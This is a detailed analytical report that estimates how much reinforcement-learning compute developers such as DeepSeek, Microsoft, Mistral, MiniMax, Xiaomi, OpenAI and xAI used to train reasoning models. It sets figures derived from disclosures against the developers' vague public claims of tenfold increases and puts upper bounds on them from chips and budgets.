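This estimate leaves out generation and some steps that Microsoft ran but didn't use. Microsoft's charts cover 125 steps, and it chose the model from step 90 because that version scored best on AIME 2024. Counting all 125 steps at 8 FLOP per parameter per token gives 7e19 FLOP. Microsoft capped answers at 31,744 tokens. If every attempt had reached that cap, the total would be about 2e20 FLOP, still a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1.

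Before RL, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi on 16 billion tokens, which takes 1.3e21 FLOP, or about 19 times the RL compute. OpenAI's o3-mini had generated the reasoning examples. The training set contained 8.3 billion unique tokens, so o3-mini generated at least ten times as much text for the fine-tuning as Phi generated during RL.

### How distillation reduces the need for RL

Both Nvidia and Microsoft relied on distillation. A student model can learn to reason from a teacher model's finished solutions without finding them through millions of attempts, most of which may fail. The teacher's developer already ran that search, and the compute it used doesn't appear in the student's budget.

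DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, and used no RL on them. For the largest, with 70 billion parameters, two to three passes over the data take about 4e21 to 5e21 FLOP. In Microsoft's tests, this model solved 69.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 78.7% for R1. Inferring its RL compute from that score would give a large number, even though the model had no RL training.

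*Magistral* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using three versions of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, Magistral Small. One was trained only on solutions from the larger Magistral Medium (distillation), one only with RL, and one with both. On AIME 2024 they scored 65.4%, 65.8% and 70.7% respectively. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, distillation alone scored 52.2%, RL alone 46.4%, and the combination 55.8%. So for this model, distillation could replace most of what RL achieved, although adding RL afterwards still improved the scores.

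Nvidia reached a similar conclusion with a much larger model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions brought the model close to R1 but not past it, and Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours of RL to go further. Distillation lets a developer catch up with an existing model using little compute, but surpassing that model can still require a large RL budget.

Another reason Microsoft's run was small is that scores stopped improving after 90 steps. The company suspected that the model was close to its ceiling, but noted that the cap on answer length may also have limited the gains, since more and more attempts reached it as training went on.

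Epoch AI concluded that neither Phi nor Nvidia's model is a good guide to RL compute at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. This is a good reason to exclude Phi but a weaker one to exclude Nvidia's run, because its chip time matches that of R1, which had no outside teacher for its reasoning. Closed developers can also use distillation by training a smaller model on the output of their own largest one, as Mistral did.

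### Magistral

Mistral describes Magistral Medium's training method in detail but does not publish enough numbers to calculate its total RL compute. The model would be a valuable second case alongside R1-Zero because Mistral trained it with RL alone, without reasoning examples from any other model. This training raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6%.

Mistral discloses that it used 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems. It reduced the batch from about 8,000 attempts to 4,000 and then 2,000 as answers grew longer and used more memory. It also raised the answer length at which a penalty began from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Mistral dropped the reference model because it considered it a waste of compute, so the compute multiplier is about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

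If the changes in batch and length happened together, the maximum number of tokens the model could produce per step without penalties fell from about 130 million to 100 million and then 67 million. Combining the largest batch with the longest answers would give about 270 million, four times the final figure.

Mistral's account of Magistral Medium's reinforcement-learning run doesn't include the number of steps, the average answer length or the chip time. It also gives no parameter count for Mistral Medium 3, the model that the run started from. Without these figures, any estimate of the run's total compute would be a guess.

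Magistral Small comes closer, because its size is public. Mistral trained it with 2,048 attempts per step and the 32,000-token limit, so each step took at most about 1.3e19 FLOP. A test run of 250 steps, the length of one of Mistral's experiments with a 24-billion-parameter model, would take up to 3e21 FLOP. A run as long as R1-Zero's would take up to 1.3e23. The upper limit is uncertain by a factor of about 40 because the number of steps is not disclosed.

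Even a complete batch count would leave out some of the generated attempts, because Mistral discarded every group of attempts that were all correct or all incorrect before it formed a batch. It doesn't report how much it discarded. In one experiment, giving partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests reduced the discarded data to a third, but Mistral kept the stricter pass-or-fail reward because it led to slightly better final scores.

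Choosing the problems, which counts as data preparation, also took a lot of compute. Mistral first had an older model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and removed those that were too easy or too hard. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model with RL only to repeat this assessment more accurately. If both rounds covered the 501,000 problems that had passed an earlier format check, they produced about 16 million solutions, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's entire RL run.

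### MiniMax-M1

The Chinese developer MiniMax released its reasoning model M1 in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost $534,700 to rent. Three weeks of continuous use is 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.07 per GPU-hour. The run used 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero and R1 combined, also on H800s.

MiniMax released two versions of M1, one limited to 40,000 tokens of output and the other to 80,000. The 40,000-token version was an intermediate stage in training the 80,000-token version, so a single training budget covers both.

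M1's run comes to 3.4e22 FLOP at R1-Zero's rate of 37 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 1.8e23 FLOP at 20% utilization. M1's run could plausibly have used its chips more efficiently than R1-Zero's did, but MiniMax doesn't publish the token count needed to check.

M1's design also lets it produce more text for the same compute. One in eight of its layers uses ordinary attention, while the others use an approximation that requires much less additional compute as the text gets longer. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax also changed the training algorithm. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the new version matched a competing method in half as many steps. Two developers may therefore get very different amounts of training from the same RL compute.

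MiniMax spent far more compute preparing the model for RL than on RL itself. It continued pretraining its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with 70% of the text drawn from science, programming, books and reasoning. With 45.9 billion active parameters, this takes 2.1e24 FLOP. The RL estimates are between 2% and 9% of that, and a smaller share once the original pretraining is included.

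The $534,700 is also the cost of one successful run, and Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of MiniMax's spending on research compute.

### The larger budgets of 2026

Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, roughly nine and three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. Xiaomi trained both models mainly on programming and other tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns, so each attempt is very long.

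*MiMo-V2.6* reports 1,568 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. These roughly 25,000 attempts contain 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or about 110,000 to 150,000 per attempt. Xiaomi's timeline shows 30 steps in each of the two runs, for a total of 81 to 111 billion tokens per model.

A single MiMo step has about a thousand times as many tokens as an average R1-Zero step, but each MiMo run had only 30 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Over the whole run, each MiMo model made about 750,000 attempts, a seventh as many as R1-Zero, but processed about three times as many tokens because each attempt was more than 20 times as long.

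The Pro model has 42 billion active parameters. Its RL compute is an estimated 4e22 to 6e22 FLOP, counting 8 FLOP per active parameter per token and adding 54 to 73% for attention at these lengths. The same method gives about 2e22 to 3e22 FLOP for Flash, which has 15 billion active parameters.

The dollar figures suggest more compute than the token estimates do. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2.6 million would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours, which at R1-Zero's rate would produce 1.7e23 FLOP, about three times the token estimate. The gap is similar for Flash, whose $0.9 million would give 6e22 FLOP.

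Several known factors could account for this gap. The token count leaves out grading, discarded attempts and reprocessing text. Whenever Xiaomi had enough finished attempts for a batch, it interrupted the rest, and the updated model had to reprocess them. An attempt of 100,000 tokens could be interrupted several times. Both runs also stopped repeatedly because of faulty memory, network problems and other failures. The gap also depends on the assumed price, and would be half as large if Xiaomi paid $4 an hour for chips of the same type.

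RL's size relative to pretraining depends heavily on whether it is measured in FLOP or dollars. Xiaomi pretrained Pro on 30 trillion tokens and Flash on 48 trillion, which takes 7.6e24 and 4.3e24 FLOP. RL adds 0.6 to 2% to that compute for Pro and 0.4 to 1.4% for Flash. But if pretraining ran at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3 and cost $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $11 million for Pro and $6 million for Flash. RL would then amount to about 24% of the pretraining cost for Pro and 14% for Flash, compared with 5.5% for R1.

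After RL, Xiaomi used a form of distillation to combine several specialist models into the final one. Some specialists had learned through RL and others only from examples. Xiaomi reports RL costs of $2.6 million and $0.9 million but gives no separate cost for the distillation.

Reflection's Beam had by far the largest RL run of the open models considered here, at roughly 7 million GPU-hours. That is almost 50 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1, and more than two and a half times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, a model with the same pretraining compute as Beam.

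At R1-Zero's rate per chip, Beam's RL would take 9e23 FLOP, or 28% of its pretraining compute. Faster chips would raise this estimate, and long waits for tools and test environments would lower it. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to more than 100% of pretraining compute. Even so, Beam is the first case here in which leaving out RL could seriously distort an estimate of total training compute.

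### The budgets compared

Chip time is a poor guide to model size. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, although their model had only 8 billion parameters. FLOP counts allow a fairer comparison between models but are less certain, because nearly every figure in the table depends on an assumed speed or answer length.

An RL budget given as a share of pretraining is also ambiguous unless the unit is stated. Chips seem to do around a tenth as much arithmetic per hour during RL as during pretraining, so an RL run that uses 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining may use only about 0.5% as many FLOP.

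| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining | What the figure counts | Disclosed or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 142,000 H800-hours; about 2e22 FLOP | 5% of chip time; 0.6% of FLOP | R1-Zero and R1, with some fine-tuning | Hours disclosed; FLOP derived from steps, batch and an assumed length |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours; 2e22 to 3e22 FLOP | Less than 0.1% of FLOP | Reasoning run only, without two short later runs | Hours disclosed; FLOP derived from generation speed |
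| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7e19 FLOP | About 0.01% of FLOP | All 125 steps shown, including 35 that Microsoft didn't use | Derived from disclosed batch and an assumed length |
| Magistral Medium | Unknown | Unknown | – | Batch sizes and length limits disclosed |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 H800-hours; 3e22 to 2e23 FLOP | At most 2 to 9% of FLOP | Full RL run for both versions | Chips, duration and cost disclosed; hours and FLOP derived |
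| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.9 million; 2e22 to 6e22 FLOP | 0.4 to 1.4% of FLOP; about 14% of cost | Generation, grading and learning; lower FLOP figure omits grading | Cost disclosed; FLOP and shares derived |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million; 4e22 to 2e23 FLOP | 0.6 to 2% of FLOP; about 24% of cost | Generation, grading and learning; lower FLOP figure omits grading | Cost disclosed; FLOP and shares derived |
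| Beam | About 7 million GPU-hours; roughly 1e24 FLOP | Roughly 30% of FLOP | Four weeks of RL on 10,500 chips | Chips and duration disclosed; hours and FLOP derived |

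## What OpenAI, xAI and others have said about theirs

Developers of closed models usually describe their RL compute as a multiple of some other amount. OpenAI gave a multiple of ten for o3, xAI gave the same multiple for Grok 4, and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, gave a multiple of twenty for its model Composer 1.5. None of the three companies published the base amount.

The statements show a trend toward more RL. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive described RL spending as small at every company. By July, xAI was presenting RL as roughly level with pretraining, and in February 2026 Cursor put Composer 1.5's post-training above its base model's pretraining. But these comparisons have different baselines and possibly different units.

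### OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3

When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The sentence comes from a passage about scaling RL, but it has no unit or starting value.

OpenAI's launch livestream included a chart of AIME accuracy against compute, on which the final version of o3 is plotted at ten times the compute of o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters did not explain the chart further, leaving viewers to work out whether the axis showed RL compute or total training compute. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images* reports that two OpenAI researchers said at the press conference that the new models had over ten times the training compute of previous versions, which suggests the axis showed total compute.

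Epoch AI concluded from the chart's lowest point that the axis most likely shows RL compute. That point is an early version of o1 that scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total compute, that version would have had a thousandth of the finished o1's training. A thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining is about 15 billion tokens, and a model trained on so little text would solve almost no competition problems. Even V3's fully pretrained base model scored only 15.6% before R1-Zero's RL began. Reading the axis as total compute would also mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on barely pretrained models, which makes little sense. If the axis shows RL compute, the early versions are snapshots from the start of o1's RL run.

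The same argument suggests that the axis leaves out supervised fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning before RL would count towards every point on the chart, so it would have to be less than a ten-thousandth of o3's figure. Two passes over DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples for R1 take about 2e21 FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 2e25 FLOP, six times the compute used to pretrain V3. For the axis to include both fine-tuning and RL, OpenAI's fine-tuning would have to be very small or o3's RL very large.

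Applying the multiple to total compute is also problematic. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If so, o1 and o3 had the same pretraining compute, and a tenfold rise in the total would require o3's RL to use more than nine times its pretraining compute. But Patel and AJ wrote two months after o3's release that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining.

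A tenfold rise in RL compute alone fits much more easily. Suppose o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, the typical share for all post-training before reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then o3's RL would use 10%, and total training compute would rise by only 9%. Multiplying o1's total by ten would overestimate o3's about ninefold.

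Even for RL alone, the multiple isn't enough to work out how many more problems or attempts o3 trained on. OpenAI also claimed a tenfold increase in the reasoning o3 does when it answers, and the two increases may overlap. In the worked example earlier, lengthening attempts from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens raised compute eighteenfold with no extra attempts. Longer attempts also tend to leave more chips idle, so a tenfold rise in chip-hours could be a smaller rise in FLOP. OpenAI has not said whether it counted chip-hours or FLOP.

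In a May 2025 talk, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts described how the company hoped to increase RL's share of training compute. Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025) has a Chinese transcript. Roberts showed GPT-4o's compute as all pretraining, added some RL for o1 and perhaps a little more for o3, and then drew a future model with a lot of RL and a later one dominated by it. He also showed an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which RL is the cherry on a cake made mostly of pretraining, and said that OpenAI wanted a cherry big enough to crush the cake.

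Roberts told the audience that the bars in his drawing were schematic and only right in direction, so their sizes shouldn't be used to estimate compute. He didn't say when RL would overtake pretraining. His talk is good evidence of OpenAI's intentions and some evidence that RL was still the smaller part of o3's training.

### What xAI multiplied by ten

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and its staff and the press used the figure of ten for at least three different comparisons.

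xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), refers to RL "at pretraining scale" on the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It says the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with xAI's own earlier runs or with anyone's.

Elon Musk Thinking's podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) includes a rough transcript of the launch livestream. Elon Musk said that training had increased tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, or a hundredfold overall. Tony Wu of xAI said the first increase was in pretraining, while the second involved putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, said Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as any other model. R&D World also understood this as a comparison with rival models, but Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much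 on Reinforcement Learning*, took the figure to mean ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

On the opening slide of xAI's Grok 4 livestream, Grok 3 and Grok 4 appeared to have the same amount of pretraining compute, and Grok 4's RL compute appeared about equal to its pretraining compute.

Suppose Grok 3 had 1 unit of pretraining and 0.1 units of RL. According to the slide, Grok 4 would then have 1 unit of each. Its RL compute would be ten times Grok 3's, as Palazzolo wrote, but its total would be only 1.8 times as large (2 against 1.1). If Grok 2 had 0.1 units in total, Grok 4 would have 20 times as much, not 100 times as Musk claimed. For Musk's second tenfold increase to be right, Grok 4 would need 10 units of RL, or ten times its pretraining, which contradicts the slide.

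Palazzolo's reading is therefore the most plausible. Ba's comparison could also be true, but xAI had little basis for it because OpenAI and most other rivals had not published their RL compute.

Whether RL matched pretraining depends on what xAI meant by "pretraining scale", which could refer to the number of chips, chip-hours or FLOP. If xAI meant chip-hours, RL would have used fewer FLOP than pretraining. It would have used about a tenth as many given the gap in FLOP per chip-hour between R1-Zero and V3's pretraining, or half as many given the midpoints of the utilization ranges that Denain and Wu assumed.

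In the announcement, xAI also claims a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of training. This probably comes on top of the tenfold increase in compute, since xAI describes "training on" more compute. But some developers report "effective" compute, which counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. If the tenfold increase already included the sixfold improvement, actual compute would have risen by only about 1.7 times.

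The size of the cluster isn't enough to calculate the RL run's compute, because xAI didn't say how long the run lasted or whether it used all 200,000 chips throughout. The company also had other uses for the chips. Musk said at the launch that xAI was already training its next foundation model and would finish within weeks.

Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 200,000 H100s for 51 days, and cost $490 million. It based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it described xAI's statements as "often vague". The estimate is therefore not independent evidence for the tenfold increase.

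Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, trained a later model, Grok 4.5, together with Cursor, which it had acquired. According to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, the official announcement mentions hundreds of thousands of training tasks, many of them in software engineering. The number of tasks is little help in estimating compute, because the length of each attempt is also needed. If the model made 16 attempts at each of 300,000 tasks, it would generate 48 billion tokens at an average of 10,000 per attempt, but 720 billion at 150,000, which is about the highest average attempt length in Xiaomi's training.

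### Anthropic's dollar figures

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described RL spending in dollars rather than multiples. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to scale up their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

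These figures are not a disclosure of Anthropic's own RL budget. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train but gave no separate figure for RL. Epoch AI was unsure whether the $0.1 million and $1 million referred to particular models or were a hypothetical example. Amodei also acknowledged that his account of DeepSeek's models was his best understanding from outside.

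DeepSeek's later disclosure supports him. The $294,000 it reported for R1 and R1-Zero together falls between his two figures, but R1's share is about $82,000, slightly below the lower figure.

Amodei also wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale with similar results". If he was right and "scale" includes RL compute, o1's RL run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and o3's cost a few million. This is weak evidence, because Amodei had no access to OpenAI's accounts. The claim also suited his argument that R1 was an expected result of a new method at its cheapest stage, not a reason to abandon export controls on chips.

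Amodei's forecast of hundreds of millions was for dollars, and the FLOP that money would buy depends on how efficiently the chips are used. Epoch AI equated that much spending with more than 1e26 FLOP, based on what V3's pretraining had cost. At R1-Zero's much lower rate of arithmetic per chip-hour, the same money would buy about a tenth as many. Amodei also gave no date and didn't specify whether the forecast covered only final runs or experiments as well.

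### Cursor's comparison with a borrowed base

Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). According to Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

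If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training compute went to RL, the two comparisons together imply that Composer 1's RL used at least roughly 5% as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

Converting that percentage into an amount of compute requires knowing the base model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 1 didn't say whether the company had started from an existing open model. When asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's main focus was RL post-training. The base model makes a large difference, since exceeding the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3 takes 3.3e24 FLOP, while exceeding that of Llama 3.1 405B takes 4e25, twelve times as much.

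If Cursor did borrow its base, the ratio also reflects who did the pretraining. For example, two companies might each have 4e24 FLOP of training compute. One downloads V3's base for free and uses all its compute for RL, which comes to about 120% of the base's pretraining compute. The other pretrains an equivalent base itself and has 0.7e24 FLOP left for RL, or about 20% of pretraining. Both use the same amount of compute, but only the first can report that RL has overtaken pretraining. Composer 1.5 is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at OpenAI, which pretrains its own models.

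Cursor has disclosed more about the base of a later model, Composer 2.5. It says the model is built on "an open base" and that 85% of the model's compute "goes into additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the base's original pretraining, the additional training and RL together used about 5.7 times as much compute as that pretraining.

But "additional training" probably includes more than RL. For Composer 2, Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, on a large dataset of mostly code before running RL. If Composer 2.5 followed the same pattern, RL would have used 1.9 times as much compute as the base model's pretraining if it made up a third of the 85%, and 0.6 times as much if it made up a tenth.

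Cursor said that training Composer 1 required running hundreds of thousands of coding environments at once. With that much tool use, post-training would overtake pretraining sooner when measured in chip-hours than in FLOP.

### Combining the statements

| Model | Statement | Most likely comparison | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 times | o1's RL compute | o1's RL compute; FLOP or chip-hours |
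| Grok 4 | Over 10 times | Grok 3's RL compute | Grok 3's RL compute; whether efficiency gains count |
| Grok 4 | Roughly equal | Its own pretraining | Pretraining compute; FLOP or chip-hours |
| Early reasoning models | $0.1 million to $1 million | None | Which models, if any; which costs |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times | Composer 1's RL compute | Composer 1's RL compute |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 1 times | Pretraining of its base | Which base; how much of post-training was RL |
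| Composer 2.5 | 85% of compute | Total, probably including the base's pretraining | Split between RL and other training |

If these statements are all true, Grok 4's RL used at least 100 times as much compute as o1's, since Ba's comparison implies at least ten times as much as o3's, and OpenAI's chart puts o3's at ten times o1's. If Grok 4's RL also used as much compute as its pretraining, o3's RL would have used at most 10% as much compute as Grok 4's pretraining, and o1's at most 1%.

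Amodei's comparison of o1 with R1 connects the chain to a known amount. A hundred times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 is 14 million. If half the GPU-hours Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 went to RL, the figure would be 123 million, almost nine times as much. The two figures are consistent because 14 million is only a minimum. OpenAI may also have used several times as much RL compute for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1, in which case estimates of o3 that start from R1 would be too low by the same factor.

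## Setting lower and upper bounds for a closed model

Five methods can turn these statements into numbers. One starts from an open model's RL compute and multiplies it. The other four set an upper bound on RL compute from the developer's chips, its budget, the time it had, or the size of the largest training runs. OpenAI and xAI have said enough about o3 and Grok 4 to try most of the methods on both. Unless noted, the calculations use Nvidia's H100, with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

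### Multiplying up from an open model

DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks, so Epoch AI suggested using its RL compute as a baseline for o1. OpenAI's tenfold step then leads to o3:

o3's RL compute ≈ R1's RL compute × (o1's ÷ R1's) × 10

If o1 used exactly as much as R1, the answer depends only on which figure for R1 goes in.

| Figure used for R1 | R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's early estimate | 6e23 FLOP | 6e24 FLOP |
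| Disclosed 147,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilization | 1.6e23 FLOP | 1.6e24 FLOP |
| The same hours at 3.7% utilization, from R1-Zero's token count | 1.9e22 FLOP | 1.9e23 FLOP |

The last row is the best estimate of the arithmetic that DeepSeek's chips performed. The middle row estimates how much arithmetic the same chip time would yield on a cluster that ran RL as efficiently as pretraining. OpenAI's chips probably ran RL at an efficiency between the two. At 10% utilization, R1's chip hours would give 5e22 FLOP, and the estimate for o3 would be 5e23 FLOP.

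The middle term in the formula, the ratio of o1's compute to R1's, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably the larger model because it costs much more to run. For the same number of tokens, a model with three times R1's 37 billion active parameters would need three times the compute. Differences in efficiency could raise or lower the ratio. DeepSeek has fewer chips than OpenAI and more reason to economize, but OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to get more from each attempt.

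If o1 had three times as many active parameters as R1 and needed three times as many tokens, its RL compute would be nine times R1's, and the last row of the table would give 1.7e24 FLOP for o3 instead of 1.9e23. If o1 had three times as many active parameters but needed only a third as many tokens, its RL compute would equal R1's.

This method produces a central guess but not a lower bound, because R1's compute is what one company used, not the least that would have worked. OpenAI could have fine-tuned o1 on a large set of good solutions first and needed less RL afterwards, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The R1 figure also includes R1-Zero. Counting only R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours lowers the o3 estimate in the last row to about 5e22 FLOP.

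OpenAI's chart of AIME scores offers a firmer floor, though a very low one. Its earliest version of o1 had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis shows RL compute, that version must have gone through at least one RL step, so o3 used at least 10,000 times the compute of one early step. A small step might have 512 attempts of 1,000 tokens each. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 1.5e17 FLOP:

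10,000 × 1.5e17 ≈ 1.5e21 FLOP

OpenAI's training steps were probably larger, and the earliest version had probably been trained for more than one step. But the lower bound is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure in the table, so it is of little use.

### Counting the chips

A developer can't use more compute than its chips could deliver in the time available:

maximum RL compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

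For Grok 4, xAI named its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The time available is roughly the gap between Grok 3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025, and Grok 4's release on 9 July, or about 150 days. At 30% utilization:

200,000 × 150 × 86,400 × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 8e26 FLOP

The chip count and utilization assumed here are both generous. The estimate uses 200,000 chips for the whole period, but the cluster started with 100,000 in September 2024 and passed 200,000 in May 2025, according to xAI's public account as reported by SiliconANGLE (2025). With 100,000 chips for the first 90 days and 200,000 for the last 60, the total falls from 720 million chip-hours to 504 million, and the upper bound falls to 5.4e26 FLOP. That reduction is slightly too large, since xAI presumably added chips gradually.

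The 150-day window could overstate or understate the time xAI spent on Grok 4's RL. If xAI pretrained a new base model for Grok 4, that took up some of the 150 days. But xAI had already run RL on Grok 3 to make a reasoning version, and it could have started Grok 4's RL before Grok 3 came out.

Utilization changes the result most. The 30% figure suits pretraining, but Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20% for RL, which gives 9e25 to 3.6e26 FLOP for 504 million chip-hours. R1-Zero's 3.7% gives 7e25 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could in principle double peak throughput and raise the upper bound, but it would help less with generation, where memory is the main limit.

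Epoch AI's published estimate for Grok 4 is 246 million H100-hours, about a third of the 720 million in the first calculation, and it covers pretraining as well as RL. Epoch AI scaled up from what was known about Grok 3's training, then calculated the cost in two ways. One multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The other spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counted the share that fell within Grok 4's training, and added the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both gave $490 million. This agreement supports the price assumptions but is little evidence for the compute estimate, because both calculations rest on the same assumptions about how much training xAI did.

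Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP in total, the largest known training run on its list. That figure is hard to reconcile with 246 million H100-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 8.9e26 FLOP in that time, so 5e26 requires 56% utilization, well above the usual 30 to 40%. The two figures are easily compatible only if xAI did most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, where 5e26 would be 28% of the peak.

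A total of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 also looks low next to Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6e26. If Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3, as xAI's launch slide suggested, that total leaves only about 4e25 for RL, less than a tenth of pretraining. But the slide showed RL about equal to pretraining. If xAI meant equal FLOP, the total should be about 9e26. If it meant equal chip-hours, and RL did between a tenth and a half as much arithmetic per chip-hour as pretraining, RL would add between 5e25 and 2.3e26, for a total of 5.1e26 to 6.9e26.

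Epoch AI's total therefore fits the chip-hour reading better. But the remainder is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, and a 10% error in either would double it or wipe it out. Starting from chip-hours is safer. Half of the 246 million chip-hours is 123 million, which gives 1.6e25 FLOP at R1-Zero's utilization, 2.2e25 at 5% and 8.9e25 at 20%.

Counting chips doesn't work nearly as well for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, mainly from the electrical power OpenAI has disclosed, that the company was using the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Over the four months between o1 and o3, that many chips could have delivered 8e26 FLOP at 20% utilization, which is 21 times the 3.8e25 FLOP Epoch AI estimates for all of GPT-4o's training. Those chips also ran ChatGPT and all the company's experiments, so a useful upper bound for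 o3 has to account for the share that went to final training runs.

### Following the money

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the expense over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion total, or $480 million, which is enough for 240 million H100-hours. If OpenAI had used all of those hours for o3's RL at 20% utilization, the training would have used 1.7e26 FLOP.

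o3 clearly did not use all of this money, which also paid for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of each range put its cost at about $390 million. The remaining $90 million would buy 45 million chip-hours, or 8e24 to 3.2e25 FLOP at 5 to 20% utilization, and o3 would have to share that compute with several other models.

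This calculation is circular. Epoch AI got the 9.6% by estimating the cost of each of OpenAI's final runs, adding the estimates and dividing by $5 billion, so multiplying $5 billion by 9.6% returns Epoch AI's original total of $480 million. If the accounting charge covered four years instead of two, the research budget would rise to $7 billion and the share would fall to about 7%, but the total would still be $480 million.

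The sum also includes a guess about RL compute, the quantity being estimated. Epoch AI assumed that RL for OpenAI's reasoning models, including the December 2024 preview of o3, took 1% to 30% as much compute as the models they were built on. For GPT-4o, it used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. Combining the extremes gives 1e23 to 1.5e25 FLOP for the RL of a model built on GPT-4o. This range reasonably reflects what well-informed outsiders believed, but it isn't separate evidence about o3.

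Using another company's share avoids the circular reasoning. At MiniMax, final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending. The same share of OpenAI's $5 billion is $1.13 billion, or about 4e26 FLOP at 20% utilization for all of the year's final runs. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of its final-run spending to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, and the upper bound for OpenAI drops to 2.2e26 FLOP.

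Even these ceilings are probably too high, because OpenAI seems to have paid more than $2 per H100-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000 during 2024, which implies roughly 2 billion H100-hours over the year. OpenAI's total compute bill, including $1.8 billion for serving customers, was about $6.8 billion. That is $3.40 per H100-hour, which lowers every ceiling above by about 40%.

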